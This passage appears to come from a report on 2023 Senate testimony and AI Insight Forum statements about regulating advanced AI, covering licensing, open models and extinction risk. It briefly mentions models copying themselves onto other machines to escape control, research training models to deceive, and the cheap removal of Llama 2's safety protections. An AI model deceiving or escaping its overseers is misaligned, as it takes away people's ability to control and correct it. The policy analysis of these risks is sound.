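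There was some evidence for the biological danger. Both men cited an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots, within an hour, suggested four possible pandemic viruses to students and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Russell also described a drug-discovery program that, in under six hours, proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. These results show that AI could supply dangerous suggestions, but neither involved making anything, and a bad actor would still have to do the laboratory work.

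### Bengio's three requests and his December statement

Bengio asked the subcommittee for action in three areas, preferably within months. The first was national and international regulation, with licences, audits and limits on systems that posed unacceptable risks. The second was much more research on AI safety, with at least as much money as the world was spending on making AI more capable. The third was research on countermeasures against rogue AI, because no regulation would be perfect.

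Bengio's most unusual request was for countermeasures, to be developed in several secure laboratories in different countries. Nonprofits would run the laboratories and governments would supervise them jointly, perhaps starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. AI experts would work there with specialists in national security and in biological and chemical weapons, and some of the results would be secret. He wanted several countries involved in case one of them stopped being a democracy while it controlled a superhuman AI.

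By December, Bengio was placing more of the burden on developers. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told the eighth forum that companies should have to demonstrate that a potentially catastrophic system was safe before they fully trained it, and he compared this with the rule for new drugs. He said companies would have less reason to invest in safety if the government had to find the faults. He also wanted regulators to have their own off-switch, because a developer might be malicious or might be making too much money from a system to turn it off.

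He was more open here about the limits of the evidence, writing that nobody could be very confident about dangers that researchers had not reproduced in a laboratory. Even so, he said, all the academic work he knew of suggested that catastrophe was "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He added a slower route to loss of control that does not require any system to rebel, in which organisations hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster and their competitors are doing the same. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell's contribution to the forum, is based partly on his July testimony.

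### Bourgon's case against building smarter-than-human AI

Bourgon gave the bleakest of the four accounts. He is CEO of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the risks of smarter-than-human AI for much longer than most. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) said that current systems did not threaten humanity's existence, but that if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the "most likely outcome" would be human extinction.

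Bourgon noted that after researchers automated chess, machines quickly left good human players behind. He expected the same to happen with science, persuasion and the pursuit of power. He argued that humans dominate the planet because they are more intelligent than other species, and that they have wiped out many of these in pursuit of their own goals, without any hostility. To avoid the same fate, people would have to make sure that AI systems' goals matched their own, which would require understanding the systems. But developers "grow" AI through training instead of designing it part by part, and when they look inside, they find trillions of numbers. MIRI believed that after more than a decade of work on alignment, nobody was anywhere near a solution, and that finding one might take generations.

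The argument is clear, but it doesn't fully support Bourgon's confidence. If nobody understands how AI systems work, nobody can be sure whether they are safe or deadly. His confidence therefore has to rest on the comparison with other species, but no species trained or tested humans before humans became dominant. Bourgon would presumably reply that the training doesn't work well enough. His case then depends on MIRI's assessment of alignment research, which he could do little more than assert in a statement limited to five pages. A reader who finds that assessment too gloomy could still accept his weaker point that it is reckless to build such a system without understanding it.

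Because he held the stronger view, he wanted a new federal office that could license the most advanced AI development. Until that office existed, he wanted companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce, which could stop development in a national security emergency. He thought voluntary policies were inadequate because companies had too much money to gain by continuing.

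Bourgon wanted the United States to lead an international coalition that would not build smarter-than-human AI or let anyone build it until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. The coalition would enforce this by controlling chips, since developers could hardly train such systems without them. Congress could start by creating a registry of where advanced chips were and who owned them, and by providing more money to stop smuggling. Eventually, countries would restrict the chips to a limited number of monitored computing centres, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

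Bourgon published the statement on the day of the forum. In a short introduction, he wrote that one of his main points in the closed session was that future AI would be different and that "the same playbook we've used for the last fifty years" would not work.

### Tegmark's case for innovation without superintelligence

At the forum on innovation, where the other guests included investors, Tegmark argued that safety rules would help innovation. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, complained that many headlines had misunderstood the pause letter, which had called for a pause only in the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not in all AI development.

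Tegmark divided AI into three categories. Narrow systems do one kind of task. Controllable general-purpose systems do many tasks, about as well as the brightest people and sometimes better. Uncontrollable systems, often called superintelligence, far exceed people at almost everything. Citing unnamed experts, he argued that the narrow and controllable systems could provide nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of, in medicine and elsewhere, with decades of growth still to come. If he was right, a ban on superintelligence would give up very little, but investors would be more likely to dispute this claim than any other part of his argument.

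Tegmark cited the nuclear industry as an example of how a disaster can set back a technology. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, he said, the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years. He thought better oversight could probably have prevented both the accident and the backlash.

Tegmark wanted companies to get independent audits and licences before deploying highly capable general-purpose systems, or narrow ones for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. Developers would have to prove their systems were suitable. He also asked for a central federal authority, cybersecurity standards, registration of large training runs and large purchases of computing hardware, legal liability for harm, and more money for safety research.

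Tegmark wanted the government to grant no licence for uncontrollable AI until it was "absolutely certain" that it could control such systems. Taken literally, this temporary ban would be permanent, because he defined uncontrollable systems as ones that people cannot control.

### Where the four differed

| Question | Russell | Bengio | Bourgon | Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control | A coordinating body, form left open | A treaty and a UN agency like the one for nuclear energy | A coalition that agrees not to build smarter-than-human AI | No specific proposal |
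| Halting development | Withdraw systems that break the rules | No full training of dangerous systems until shown to be safe | No smarter-than-human AI for now | No licences for uncontrollable AI |
| Standard of safety | Eventually, mathematical proof | Scientific evidence, with several layers of defence | Broad scientific consensus | Absolute certainty for uncontrollable AI |
| Open models | Possible liability for those who release them | A regulator decides on release | Not discussed | Limits on release as a condition of a licence |

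The sharpest conflict was between Bengio and Bourgon, though both wanted international control. By December, Bengio was proposing that democratic governments fund several frontier AI laboratories, so that if one advanced system went rogue, the others could help defend against it. Bourgon's coalition wanted to bar everyone, including governments, from building smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe. Bengio saw the danger in his own proposal and warned against starting a race. If alignment is as far off as Bourgon believed, the laboratories might create the kind of rogue system they were meant to defend against. But a ban without defences looks worse if a criminal or a hostile government is likely to build a dangerous system anyway.

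They also differed on China. In July, Bengio said the world first needed to agree on safety rules with China, while keeping work on countermeasures among allies. Bourgon wanted export controls strong enough to make it almost impossible for countries outside the coalition to train the most powerful systems. Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month before the hearing, told Blumenthal that people had slightly overstated the threat from China, where developers were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. If so, the United States had more time to regulate than people who feared a race believed. But Russell also said China intended to lead the world in AI and was investing heavily.

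Bengio's and Bourgon's standards of safety would lead to very different laws. Bengio asked for enough evidence to call a system "sufficiently safe", since a perfect guarantee might never be possible. A regulator could apply that standard, as drug regulators do, though it would have to decide how much risk was acceptable. Bourgon's standard, scientific consensus, would be far harder to meet, and any group of prominent dissenters could prevent it for years, which he would probably consider an advantage.

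Bengio was the most worried of the four about open models, which anyone can download and alter, though he had supported open-source software throughout his career. He asked the government to stop companies from releasing more large trained models, and quoted a question from Hinton: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" In December, Bengio added that someone had removed the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Tegmark similarly argued that releasing a model is irreversible.

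Russell was less hopeful about stopping the spread of software, which he called "essentially impossible" to police. He suggested that developers who released dangerous models might share liability for the results, as a company would if it sold enriched uranium in supermarkets. For people whom lawsuits would not deter, he relied on his plan for hardware that runs only safe programs. Bourgon did not mention open models, but his plan also depended on hardware. A downloaded model would be much less dangerous if nobody outside a monitored computing centre had the chips to build on it.

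## What AI developers who asked for regulation told Congress

Altman and Amodei, whose companies were building the kind of systems Bourgon and Tegmark wanted to forbid, also asked Congress for rules, though neither wanted a ban. Altman proposed a licensing agency in May, and Amodei proposed compulsory safety tests in July. In December, Anthropic asked for no new law in its paper for the eighth forum, and both companies changed their positions again before the end of 2026.

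### Altman's proposal for licences

Altman's opening statement on 16 May was mostly about what AI could do for people. His main proposal, one cautious sentence in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, was that the government "might consider" licensing and testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

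The proposal became firmer under questioning. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the agency should be able to take a licence away.

He gave his fullest answer to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone. Kennedy asked what two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman listed three:

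- A new agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability, and could withdraw the licence.
- Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
- Independent experts would check whether a model met the standards.

Kennedy asked if he would be qualified to run such a system. Altman said he loved his current job.

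Altman came closest that day to describing loss of control when he mentioned a test for whether a model could copy itself, since people would struggle to switch off a model that had spread to machines they did not own. He gave the test as an example and did not say how likely he thought self-copying was.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the threshold would lie. Altman said the easiest measure would be the computing power used to train a model, though the figure would have to fall as training became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on a model's abilities, which he said would be harder to write into law but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him, he suggested the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents.

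The first of these would be hard to apply. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Hawley that the power of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, so GPT-4 might already have needed a licence. But he told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what models could do then. AGI is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

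Altman wanted lighter rules for small companies, open-source developers and independent researchers, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He also told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that having only a few companies at the leading edge had some benefits, because the government would have fewer to watch. Opponents of licensing thought OpenAI, a market leader, was asking for protection from competitors.

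For international oversight, Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. He admitted that the idea sounded naive, but thought it could work. The best models needed scarce chips, and the United States had power over the companies involved, so it could set standards that other countries would have to adopt. When Graham raised China, Altman said the controls did not need to come from a world organisation as long as they had global effect. In this scheme, chips are a reasonable substitute for uranium while a model is being trained, but the trained model is a file that anyone who steals it can copy.

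Altman rejected the six-month pause. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He asked what would happen when the pause ended, and argued that models should instead have to pass audits and meet safety standards. He did expect that OpenAI would sometimes need to stop because it had found something it did not understand.

### The question about Altman's worst fear

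Blumenthal began his questions about jobs by quoting an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was.

The line is plainly about survival, but Altman accepted the suggestion and talked about jobs. He expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create better ones. He urged senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said that it was good at tasks, not whole jobs. Blumenthal then moved on to the other witnesses. After giving his own view of employment, Marcus said he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear. He pointed out that Altman had never told them what his worst fear was, and he thought it was "germane to find out".

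Blumenthal let Altman reply. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction or an AI system that people could not control, and Blumenthal did not ask again.

Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks later, which suggests he was not being evasive. Near the end of the hearing he also said, without being asked, that senators had spent most of their time on current risks and should also discuss more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. Marcus, who was no ally of OpenAI, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting beside him.

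In the exchange, senators heard a request for strong regulation but only a vague account of the danger behind it. When Altman suggested labeling AI-generated images, Hirono replied that this did not require "an entire licensing scheme". She was right, and only Altman's point about AGI explained why he wanted licensing.

### Amodei's forecast of biological misuse

In his testimony to the Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) concentrated on a much more specific medium-term danger, the use of AI to make biological weapons. He had worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which he introduced as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit.

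According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei argued that the public had some protection already because some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks and takes a lot of expertise to use. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge. They found that current tools could fill in some of the steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extended the trend to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw a "substantial risk" that these would fill in all the missing pieces, so that many more people could carry out large-scale attacks.

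When Hawley later asked the witnesses for their most important recommendations, Amodei estimated that the danger would arrive in 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

Amodei gave no figures for how often or how much the models had helped, and said only that the officials Anthropic had briefed found the results disquieting. He had good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, but without them nobody at the hearing could judge whether two to three years was a careful estimate or a guess. He was forecasting a risk, so the absence of an attack by 2026 would not prove him wrong.

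Laboratory skill was a second difficulty, as it was with the student exercise that Bengio and Russell cited. If would-be attackers mainly lacked hands-on practice, AI could answer every question correctly and still add fewer attackers than Amodei feared.

Amodei was less definite about AI systems acting on their own. He thought truly autonomous models were further away than the biological danger, but perhaps not by much. Blumenthal asked about AutoGPT, software that let an ordinary chatbot take actions on the internet. Amodei said such systems were not very effective yet and he saw little danger in them, but he found the direction "quite concerning".

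### Amodei's three requests

Amodei first asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models stored on company servers, which a foreign government or a criminal group might steal. He wanted to keep the technology from dangerous people and to protect the American lead, so that the United States could regulate its own companies strictly without falling behind. Hawley turned the discussion to Taiwan, which a very large share of AI chips passed through. Amodei thought moving production to the United States would take five to seven years, by which time he expected the biological danger to have already arrived.

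Second, Amodei asked Congress to require new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests", including tests by outsiders and government national security experts, before companies could release them to the public. He compared AI models with cars and airplanes. He did not call this licensing, but a law that keeps a model off the market until it passes a government-approved test does much the same thing. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened fast.

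Amodei's third proposal was to fund work on measuring AI systems. He said the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", and that it was hard to find all of a system's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely, which itself created the risk. Without reliable measurements, he said, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". He suggested funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, and the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give more researchers access to computing power.

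This was a serious weakness in Amodei's second request, since he wanted Congress to require tests that nobody yet knew how to design. He acknowledged the problem, predicting that at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, a system would pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe, so he also wanted a way to recall or modify models after release. He agreed with Blumenthal that testers needed a high level of expertise, but cared more that the rules could change as they learned. Early aircraft inspectors, he said, would have known very little about why planes crash.

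Amodei applied similar reasoning to open models. He thought those already released carried fairly limited risks, and he did not object to small and medium-sized ones. A company that runs a large model itself can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but it can do none of these things once it has let others download the model. Anthropic sold access to models it kept on its own servers, so the argument also favoured its business model. The argument is still sound. Amodei challenged supporters of open models to find safeguards that users could not easily remove.

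### Musk, Kaplan and Mądry at the forums

Musk asked for regulation in broader terms. After the first forum in September, he told reporters that AI needed a referee, as a sport does. He was by then entering the industry himself, having announced his own AI company, xAI, after signing the pause letter.

Kaplan's paper for the eighth forum was far more detailed than Amodei's testimony, and calmer. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) said twice that existing systems did not pose "an imminent concern". He also noted that almost everyone who had claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong.

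Kaplan was worried because progress had become fairly predictable. In 2019, several of Anthropic's future founders had worked out "scaling laws", which showed that AI systems improve steadily as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. Training one still cost far less than a scientific project such as the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could afford to go much further. Kaplan thought AI might have an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution, perhaps starting within a decade. He thought people might find it hard to control systems as intelligent as their designers, and that rapid progress could disrupt employment and the balance of power between countries.

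Kaplan also defended Anthropic's decision to build the technology it warned about. He argued that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers needed to work with the largest models. In one line of work, researchers deliberately trained small, weak models to deceive so that they could study deception before it appeared in a dangerous system. He accepted that such research could also speed up the release of dangerous technology, and called the choice a balancing act. Safety research is a fair reason for somebody to build the largest models, but a weaker one for a company that also sells them, since sales push towards faster release.

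Kaplan did not base his remarks on a proposed law, as Amodei had, but described the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic had published in September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the government's rules for handling dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards for models that could do more damage. If a model's abilities exceeded what Anthropic's safeguards could handle, the company would have to pause training more powerful models until it had improved the safeguards. Kaplan thought this would give companies a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because solving them would let training continue.

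He called such policies a "prototype" for possible regulation, but did not ask Congress to require them or to create a licensing system. A company can change a pause rule it wrote for itself, and Bourgon's objection to voluntary policies also applies.

OpenAI's contribution came from Mądry, whose in-house team did the kind of testing that Altman had told Kennedy the law should require. Later that month, OpenAI published its own voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework.

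### The biological forecast in 2025 and 2026

Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to a date between July 2025 and July 2026. Around the start of that period, both companies decided they could no longer rule out the danger. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not show that the model was below the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

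These decisions show that the companies took the forecast seriously, but they are weak evidence that it came true, because both were precautions and each company was judging its own product.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested this more directly. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and gave them laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

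The result supports the doubt about practical skill, because the AI models of mid-2025 had not filled in all the missing pieces for people without training. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its overall estimate was compatible with AI more than doubling success on a typical task or slightly reducing it. The trial also tested beginners, whereas a trained biologist might need help with only one or two steps. The result cannot settle the later part of Amodei's forecast, because developers released much stronger models afterwards.

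In 2023, Amodei forecast that the biological danger would come in 2025 or 2026. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI had already created very real risks to computer security and that biological risks "may soon follow". By his own account, the biological danger was coming later than he had forecast.

### How the companies' positions changed

OpenAI was the first to change its position. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful AI would badly damage the American lead. Two years earlier, he had told Graham that such systems should need a licence. He had also warned then that regulation might slow American companies and help China, but by 2025 he gave that worry more weight than the case for approval.

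During the same period, Anthropic supported transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. It backed California's SB 53 in 2025, and similar bills in New York and Illinois. Amodei wrote in his essay that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

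The explanation is reasonable, but it leaves out that he asked for more than disclosure when he testified in July 2023. He told senators that models should pass safety tests before release, and that without restraints in place by about 2025 "we're going to have a really bad time".

Amodei's 2026 proposal therefore largely returns to what he first asked for and adds detail. It would require models trained with more than a set amount of computing power to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research in ways that worsen the other three. The government could block a release only if it found the risk from one of these dangers unacceptable, and there would be protections against political favouritism. Amodei modelled the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He added that the most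 powerful systems might eventually be more like nuclear material than airplanes and need even stricter rules.

OpenAI changed course again as well. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

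## What opponents of licensing and of extinction claims told Congress

Christina Montgomery of IBM, who spoke right after Altman at the hearing on 16 May, was the first to oppose his call for licences. She asked Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Over the following months, others objected that licences would cripple open models. A few also said there was little or no evidence for the fear of extinction.

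These objections are independent of one another, though people often treat them as one. Montgomery did not mention extinction in her opening statement. The chief executive who wrote to the Judiciary subcommittee to defend open models had signed the pause letter. A think-tank analyst who compared AI doomsday talk to fears about a particle collider still wanted an institute to watch for AGI.

### IBM and precision regulation

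Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and sat on a committee that advised the president on AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, she called AI "just a tool" and proposed "precision regulation", meaning rules on particular uses of AI. It had four elements:

- **Different rules for different risks:** the strictest rules would cover the uses that could do most harm to people and society.
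- **Clear definitions:** the government would say which uses were high-risk, so that companies knew which rules applied to them.
- **Transparency:** people would know when they were dealing with an AI system, and could ask for a real person.
- **Proof of impact:** for higher-risk uses, companies would have to test their systems for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they had done so.

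When Durbin asked why a large company would want regulation, Montgomery said that rules should apply at "the point at which technology meets society". For example, a company can use the same language model to write advertisements or to sort job applicants, but only the second use can unfairly deny someone a job. A regulator who examines hiring knows which mistakes matter and can draw on existing discrimination law, while one who examines only the model cannot tell how it will be used.

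This approach works well when a company openly puts an AI system to use. But requiring impact assessments would not stop a terrorist from asking a chatbot for help with a virus, or a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers before anyone has put it to use. Montgomery told the senators that "these systems are within our control today". Altman would have agreed about GPT-4, but he wanted licences mainly for later systems.

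IBM had money at stake because it sold AI to other businesses, and a licensing agency might have required it to get permission for its models. Montgomery said IBM was developing technology to document what a model had been trained on and to monitor its behaviour. Compulsory assessments would create customers for that technology. But she said IBM had been asking for precision regulation for years, so it did not invent the idea to counter Altman.

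### Should rules cover the model or only its uses?

Ng argued more fully for the same distinction at the eighth forum, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. Ng is a computer scientist who runs AI Fund, which builds and invests in AI start-ups. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a car. Governments can list the dangers of blenders and cars and write rules for each, he argued, but would struggle to write sensible rules for motors in general.

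Ng opposed regulating AI models by size. President Biden's October executive order on AI used the amount of computing power behind a model as a sign of risk, and Altman had told Ossoff that computing power would be the easiest threshold for a licence. Ng argued that a 2-horsepower motor and a 100-horsepower motor can both power an armed drone or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, and that small and large AI models can likewise both give bad medical advice or control a weapon.

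Ng conceded that people can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones. His comparison of models to motors is also flawed, because engineers know what a bigger motor will do before they switch it on, while AI developers often discover what a larger model can do only after training it. Even Stability AI (2023), which opposed broad rules on models, told the Judiciary subcommittee that larger models "may pose a greater risk of misuse, adaptation, or weaponization". Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but it is one of the few available before a model has any users.

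Ng preferred to measure risk by the type of application and its reach. He argued that a chatbot with 100 million users needs more oversight than a research project with 100. Reach is a sensible measure for misinformation, where harm grows with the audience, but a poor one for biological weapons, where one user may be enough to cause the harm.

Mark Surman, another opponent of licensing, made the clearest objection to regulating only applications. He was president of the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox web browser. In *Written Submission*, Surman (2023) told the sixth forum that proposals to regulate only applications should be "met with skepticism". He described a mental-health company whose chatbot, built on a large laboratory's model, gives patients harmful advice. The company might catch some of the bad answers, but if the model tends to invent facts, the laboratory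 that trained it is usually better placed to fix that. Surman therefore wanted legal liability to reach everyone from the developer of the model to the company that sells the product. Under this approach, Congress could reject licences and still regulate the developers of models.

### Why supporters thought open models were safer

Stability AI argued for open models in a letter dated 13 May, which the subcommittee printed with the record of Altman's hearing. The company was best known for Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, wrote that he was one of the few heads of AI companies who had signed the pause letter.

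Mostaque's company argued that outsiders can test an open model, look for dangers and develop safeguards, whereas with a closed model they may have to trust the developer. It said open models also protect data, since a bank can train one on its own computers without showing its customers' records to another company. The bank can also check for itself how reliable the result is. Public agencies, the company argued, would not have to depend on a few suppliers. The letter cited the Linux operating system, which runs on US Navy submarines and destroyers, as an open technology that people already trust. In August, Ben Brooks of Stability AI urged the same policy in written answers to another Judiciary subcommittee, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2023).

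Surman had the best concrete evidence for openness. Researchers had used open models to develop a way of testing chatbots' safety filters, and it exposed a weakness in popular closed chatbots too. But the same method can be used to get past the filters, and publishing it gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time.

Martin Casado was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups. In his statement to the eighth forum (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023), he compared open-source software to peer review and said that having "thousands, if not millions, of eyes" searching for flaws made overbearing regulation unnecessary. Much of his wording matches the statement that the firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, filed for the second forum in October, so senators should have counted the two as one opinion. VentureBeat noted that Andreessen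 attended that forum a week after publishing his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

The comparison with ordinary software is seriously flawed because people can read software code, but nobody can yet read the numbers inside a trained model in the same way. Casado replied to this objection that recent advances in the industry "have now solved this problem". He cited no research, and the claim was wrong. Marcus had told senators in May that even the makers of these systems did not entirely understand them, and Stability AI said in its letter that a model's outputs could be difficult to explain. Thousands of people can still usefully test an open model, but they are not checking it line by line.

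Open models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. Ng argued that if AI makes software weaknesses easier to find, defenders will benefit most, because they can fix them quickly. He made an exception for cases where attacker and defender are badly matched, such as a foreign government attacking a regional bank. His argument holds for programs that their owners keep up to date. But nobody can recall an open model, as Tegmark had told the second forum, so the dangerous version stays in circulation even after a corrected one is released.

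Schumer accepted part of the case. In his prepared closing statement for the eighth forum (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*), he said that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, but only if the leading companies became more open themselves.

### Competition, universities and China

The economic argument for open models is simpler and stronger. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but many can adapt one that somebody else has released. Surman argued from Mozilla's history that without the open-source Firefox, web browsers might never have faced real competition. He feared that restrictive licensing would turn a few dominant companies into "AI's gatekeepers". Casado similarly argued that universities, which rarely have the money to build large models, would lose the chance to study them.

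Casado also wrote that if American AI developers slowed down, the United States would lose ground in cybersecurity, intelligence and warfare, and China would have more influence over how the world used the technology. This argument is in some tension with his defence of open models, since Chinese developers can download American open models too.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September that open release would let Americans improve AI faster than their adversaries could obtain the models and build on them (LeCun 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He did not explain how, given that foreign rivals can get each model the day it is released. Mark Zuckerberg had made a better argument at the first forum six days earlier (Zuckerberg 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*). He said that the next-best open model came from Abu Dhabi, and that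 if the world was going to build on an open model, it should be an American one. Wide use of an American model would give the United States influence over the standard, but not necessarily a technical lead.

All these speakers had something to gain. The kind of start-ups Andreessen Horowitz funds save money by building on free models, and licences would cost them money. Stability AI supported its research by adapting open models for customers. Mozilla was investing in AI through its own laboratory, but Surman was the only one of the group who warned senators about his own side. He wrote that many companies used "narratives of openness as a facade" to advance their interests, and that a large company that released open models as part of its business strategy should not get the same leniency as a small nonprofit. Meta fits that description, though he did not name any company.

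### Meta's conditions

Early in 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days the whole model was on the open internet. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg in June to ask how this had happened. In the letter, quoted in the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they complained that anyone in the world could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight". By the first forum, Meta had released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for download.

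Zuckerberg told the forum that Meta was "not zealots about this" and kept some of its work closed. He said the company made its open models safer by choosing the training data carefully, having people inside and outside the company attack the models, and training them further to behave well. Cloud companies then added filters to the versions that "most people will actually use". Protecting most people helps with everyday harms such as bad advice, but the danger from mass-casualty weapons comes from the few who would avoid the filters. Bengio later told senators that someone had cheaply removed Llama 2's protections.

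Zuckerberg also said that Meta would reconsider open release if AI systems came "close to the level of superintelligence". So even the largest supporter of open models thought some might be too dangerous to release. LeCun likewise said that not every model should be open. But Zuckerberg did not say how Meta would know when to stop, which it would have to know before releasing a model. Meta made its money mainly from advertising, so giving models away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI or Anthropic, which sold access to theirs.

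He kept the reservation in 2024, when he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" but also said on a podcast that a significant change in what AI could do might make open release unsafe (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 he published another essay in favour of open source. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that AI models, including Meta's own, had by then hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

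### Omaar's comparison with the particle collider

Few opponents of licensing argued in any detail that extinction was unlikely. Casado complained about "AI doomerism" and said that people who predicted the end of humanity offered "minimal or no data", but he did not examine their reasoning. LeCun gave a reason to think that the danger was distant. He said that language models could barely reason and that no robot could learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher as a child can. But he was describing the systems of 2023, and he admitted that language models had surprised him by working so well, which gave him reason to be modest about predicting what would come next.

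Omaar (2023) made a more careful argument in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. Hodan Omaar was a policy analyst at ITIF, a technology think tank that sells no AI but receives some of its funding from technology companies. She began with three ways extremely powerful AI might destroy humanity or permanently limit its future. It might do something its makers never intended, or a terrorist or hostile state might misuse it. It might also upset the balance between nuclear powers, for example by locating the weapons a country relied on to retaliate after an attack. This could increase the risk of war even if both countries kept control of their AI.

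Omaar objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had popularised that spring. She thought religious language made the subject more frightening without adding any facts. She compared fears about AI to some people's earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists had published papers discussing the possibility, but it did not happen, and she thought it would have been a mistake to stop the research.

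The collider comparison shows that serious experts can take up a frightening claim that is wrong, but it doesn't establish that the extinction claim about AI is wrong. Physicists could check their fear against nature, because for billions of years cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with greater energy than the collider's. Nobody has a similar record for machines more capable than people. The collider's operators also commissioned safety reviews before switching it on, which is closer to what Bengio wanted than to having no rules.

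Omaar wrote that some experts were warning about AGI while others dismissed the warnings, and that policymakers could not know who was right, so they had to prepare for the risk. She doubted that an international scientific panel, like the one on climate change, would help yet, because research on AI safety was too thin to support a firm consensus. Instead she proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, devise tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan whom to alert.

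An agreed definition of AGI would have helped the senators, because their witnesses used the term loosely. But the institute would give a warning only once AGI existed, which Bourgon and Bengio thought could be too late. Companies would also take part voluntarily, so the one with the most to hide could stay out.

### Ng's estimate of one in ten million

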